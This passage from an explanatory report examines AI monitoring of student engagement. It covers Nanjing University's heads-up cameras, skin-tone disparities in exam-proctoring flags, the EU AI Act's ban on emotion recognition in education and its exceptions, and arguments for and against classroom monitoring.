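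The same rule can widen a gap between groups in missed cases. Suppose every student in two groups is disengaged in ten lessons, and the software detects this 48 per cent of the time in one group and 30 per cent in the other. About 57 per cent of the first group will reach five flags, compared with 15 per cent of the second.

A teacher may also treat five flags as five separate pieces of evidence, even if the software has made the same error five times because one corner of the room is dark.

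### Monitoring that schools have installed

According to China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026), Nanjing University in China reportedly put cameras and analysis software in 113 classrooms and lecture halls in the summer of 2026, under a contract worth about 31 million yuan. The software can reportedly track whether students' heads are up or down and whether the lecturer is standing, sitting or walking, and flag "sensitive words" in discussions. A leaked screenshot from one lecture listed 159 students expected, 95 present and 70 late, with a "heads-up rate" of 92.63 per cent (88 of the 95). Many students had computers on their desks, and the rate doesn't measure how many of the 88 were listening.

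Shen Bin's commentary *一流学府何必强求抬头率？* (2026) criticises Nanjing University's use of AI to count raised heads in class. It describes a teacher's message warning that attendance data would affect marks and could bar students from sitting an exam. The university denied this on 4 November. It also said the system no longer counts raised heads and does not collect facial data without authorisation, according to Caixin's *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026). Caixin found that several other universities had introduced similar systems.

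Sixth Tone's *Heads Up! Can China's AI Classrooms Really Tell When Students Are Learning?* (2026) describes how the cameras changed lecturer Han Yanyan's teaching. She dropped her usual jokes, kept close to the textbook and found herself telling students to look at her. She relaxed after some months, when she saw that nobody had been disciplined over the data. Students at two other universities told the outlet that staff had said heads-up rates now count in teachers' evaluations. These are individual accounts, but the change Han describes could happen even if the software made no errors.

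A heads-up counter is much simpler than the classifiers trained on DAiSEE or EngageNet, so these cases don't show that such classifiers are widely used. But the counter has the same problem with setting skew. If students in one course take notes by hand, their lecturer could get a worse evaluation than a colleague whose students sit back and watch.

*Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, lists gauging pupils' "engagement" among the uses of face technology in schools, but its main examples concern identification. The Indian state of Karnataka plans to take attendance by face scan in more than 52,000 schools and link the system to the database for free midday meals. A school district in Texas has face recognition at 32 entrances.

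### Unequal flags in online exams

The closest field evidence of unequal outcomes from student video comes from exam proctoring software, which films students during remote exams and reports suspicious events to the instructor. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022) covers 357 students in four science and technology courses at the University of Louisville in Kentucky. The data come from one exam per course in autumn 2020, proctored with Respondus Monitor. Two researchers sorted the students' photographs into six skin tone categories, but they agreed only 47 per cent of the time, so the team merged the six into three.

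| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per exam | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Share of exam with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

About four-fifths of the gap in flags between the darker and lighter groups comes from "missing from frame" flags, which suggests that the face detector is the source. The averages may exaggerate the typical gap, because at least one student had 57 flags, and one such student would add 1.4 to the average of a group of 41. The researchers' significance tests used ranks, so they don't depend on such extremes.

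To check whether behaviour explained the gap, the researchers watched the 298 videos that were still available. They saw possible cheating in twelve, none of Black students, and the program had given eight of the twelve its lowest priority for review. They found no difference between groups in how often students left the frame or covered their faces. Students with darker or medium skin more often had light coming from behind or from the side. Lighting had no overall link with flags, though it could still matter more for darker skin. The students got extra flags whatever the cause, but the study can't fully separate the effects of the software from those of the rooms.

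Men and women had similar numbers of flags overall, but the researchers conclude that women with darker skin fared worst, with 5.6 times as many flags as lighter-skinned women. The comparison with darker-skinned men is less secure, because the study included only 24 darker-skinned women and 17 darker-skinned men, and the software detected their faces at similar rates (78 and 81 per cent of the time). Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Watching the watchers*, also found that proctoring software flagged people with some skin tones more readily.

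Proctoring software checks for absent faces and forbidden behaviour, while an engagement classifier estimates a student's state from a face it has already detected. The Louisville results therefore can't show whether observers' labels or group-label skew lead to unequal engagement scores. They are relevant to face detection, which both kinds of software need. An engagement system that discards clips with no detected face would leave out students with darker skin more often, while one that counts an undetected face as looking away would flag them more often.

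The study covers only the instructor's report and doesn't show that more students with darker skin faced accusations. Press reports of individual cases describe other harms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* describes Areeb Khan, a law student whose exam software could not identify his face for a practice bar exam and attributed the failure to poor lighting. Adding light and moving to the brightest room in his flat, the bathroom, did not help. A press digest from the University of Wisconsin–Madison includes an article on students there who had to pause a test, or could not take it, because software failed to recognise darker-skinned faces.

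### What the EU bans

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act has banned selling, introducing or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to developers as well as schools.

Recital 44, part of the Act's preamble, gives the reasons. The scientific ones are that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that the systems have limited reliability (they are often wrong), limited specificity (one expression can accompany several states) and limited generalisability (they may fail on new people or in new places). The recital also cites the risk of discrimination and intrusion into people's rights, particularly where one side has power over the other, as schools do over students.

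The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* class the use of emotion recognition to infer students' "interest and attention" as prohibited, in online and ordinary classes and at any age. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the same example. A company might argue that its engagement classifier falls outside the ban because the Act's examples of emotions, such as happiness, shame and satisfaction, do not include attention. The guidelines are persuasive but not binding, as BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) notes, so a court could read the Act more narrowly.

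The Commission's other examples turn on what the software infers and from what data:

| Use | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Tracking where students look during an online exam | Allowed, unless the system also infers emotions such as anxiety |
| Noting that a person smiles | Not emotion recognition |
| Concluding that the person is happy | Emotion recognition |
| Inferring emotion from written text | Outside the ban, because text isn't biometric data |
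| Inferring emotion from typing rhythm, face or posture | Inside the ban |
| Training actors or teachers through role-play | Allowed if the results can't affect their assessment |

On this reasoning, a system that only counted raised heads might be legal in the EU, because it detects a visible movement. If the school used the count to judge students' interest, the ban would probably apply. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a single score for a whole class, since it concerns the emotions of "a natural person". The Commission says the ban does not cover systems that measure the general mood of a crowd, but software that scored each face and then averaged the results would still be inferring individuals' emotions.

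The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers tools that help students with autism, for example, but not general monitoring of well-being, motivation or burnout. Therapeutic systems must be certified medical devices. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not property. An employer may measure boredom only where a lapse in concentration would be dangerous, such as around hazardous machines, and may not reuse the data to judge performance.

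Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points to several gaps. It is unclear whether the ban covers software that infers emotions only as a secondary function, and whether moods count as emotions. The definition of biometric data is also in dispute. The Commission counts data from any technical processing of a face, while EU data protection law counts only data from processing that can identify a person. Under the narrower definition, an engagement classifier that never identifies anyone could escape the ban.

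### Duties for permitted systems

Emotion recognition outside workplaces and education is legal in the EU but counts as high-risk. An engagement classifier in a language app that someone chooses to use at home would fall into this category. Software that monitors exams for cheating is also high-risk, under a separate heading.

Article 10 of the Act sets duties for the data behind high-risk systems, and these match the skews in engagement datasets quite closely. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Their statistical properties must suit the groups the system is intended for, which concerns demographic skew. Developers must also account for the place, context and behaviour the system is intended for, which concerns setting skew. They must look for biases likely to lead to discrimination and take steps to correct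 them. The article sets no minimum number of people per group, so it doesn't establish whether 32 women would be enough.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for this class of system from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not change the ban in schools. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that transparency duties generally still apply from 2 August 2026. For emotion recognition, this means telling people that the system is operating on them.

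The amendments also changed the rule on using sensitive data, a legal category that includes ethnic origin and health but not gender or age, to test for bias. The new Article 4a lets developers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also protect the sensitive data against reuse, give no other party access to it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Article 4a extends this permission, under the same conditions, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, but does not require them to test for bias.

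The safeguards protect the people in the dataset, but they make it harder to check a developer's work. An outside team could not simply take the ethnicity labels and repeat the test, and a developer who had deleted the labels would have to collect them again to test a later version. Software that guesses ethnicity is too unreliable to solve the problem. The Act bans systems that infer individuals' race from their faces, but the Commission's guidelines exempt the labelling of lawfully collected datasets.

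### Rules elsewhere

New York State has banned face recognition in schools, according to Privacy International. The EU rule instead bans inferring emotions, so a classifier that estimated engagement without identifying anyone would break it but might not be covered by a ban on face recognition. A school in the EU could identify pupils at the gate without breaking that rule, although data protection law would still apply. Privacy International also notes that the UN special rapporteur on education called in late 2024 for governments to keep face recognition out of schools and universities, though the call is not binding.

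Sixth Tone reports that a public outcry forced Nanjing University in China to back down. Other universities there are continuing their trials. Data protection law can also restrict emotion recognition even where no specific ban exists. In 2022, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken EU data protection rules by analysing the emotions in employees' and customers' voices, and ordered the bank to stop.

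### Should schools use it at all?

Supporters want the software to help teachers without replacing their judgement. *AI as an Extra Set of Eyes* (2026), published in the technology retailer CDW's EdTech Magazine, presents AI observation as a glimpse of students' experience that teachers can combine with what they already know. In a large online class a teacher can't watch every face, so even an imperfect alert from the software might bring help to a student who would otherwise get none.

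Luján-Mora (2025), in *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments*, reports more direct evidence of benefit from a system that processes emotional data on students' own devices and connects to Moodle, a widely used online course platform. Participation rose by 15 per cent and average performance by 12 per cent. These gains are evidence that the software helped only if similar students without it improved less over the same period, since students may work harder when they know a new system is monitoring them.

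The AI Act doesn't apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research. European data protection authorities called inferring people's emotions with AI "highly undesirable" and wanted a general ban, but they also accepted exceptions for health and research. Measuring the gaps between groups requires such research, though consent is still a problem when the researcher also marks the participant's exams.

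Some objections to monitoring depend on its errors. Ye Kefei, a blogger whom China Digital Times translated, points out that a student with a bent head may be concentrating on a textbook, while one with a raised head may be daydreaming. Better software might tell the two apart. But Ye also argues that monitoring has no place in a university, whatever the technology, because a university depends on trust between adults. Shen expects students to act attentive for the cameras. Another Chinese commentator would accept some monitoring, but only after consultation and with the consent of staff and students.

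Privacy International's objections would also apply if the software were equally accurate for all groups. Children generally can't give legal consent, and neither they nor their parents have much choice when the school holds the power. Teachers may accept the cameras for fear of losing their jobs. More accurate software could make the intrusion worse. Students can now hide boredom by looking interested, and software that detected the boredom anyway would take away that choice. The recital to the EU ban includes both accuracy concerns and objections like these, so better accuracy would weaken only part of the case for the ban.

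Teachers have always watched students' faces, and Whitehill and colleagues built their classifier to reproduce the impressions teachers form that way. But a teacher's glance leaves no record for an administrator to add up, and a student can correct a wrong impression by speaking. Much of the disagreement therefore concerns who sees the estimates and whether they can affect marks or jobs. A program that showed its estimate only to the student and then deleted it would avoid many of the harms, though the teacher would have no dashboard. The EU ban has no exception for processing on a student's own device. Under the Commission's guidelines, a student may choose a language app with emotion recognition for private study, but a school may not require it.
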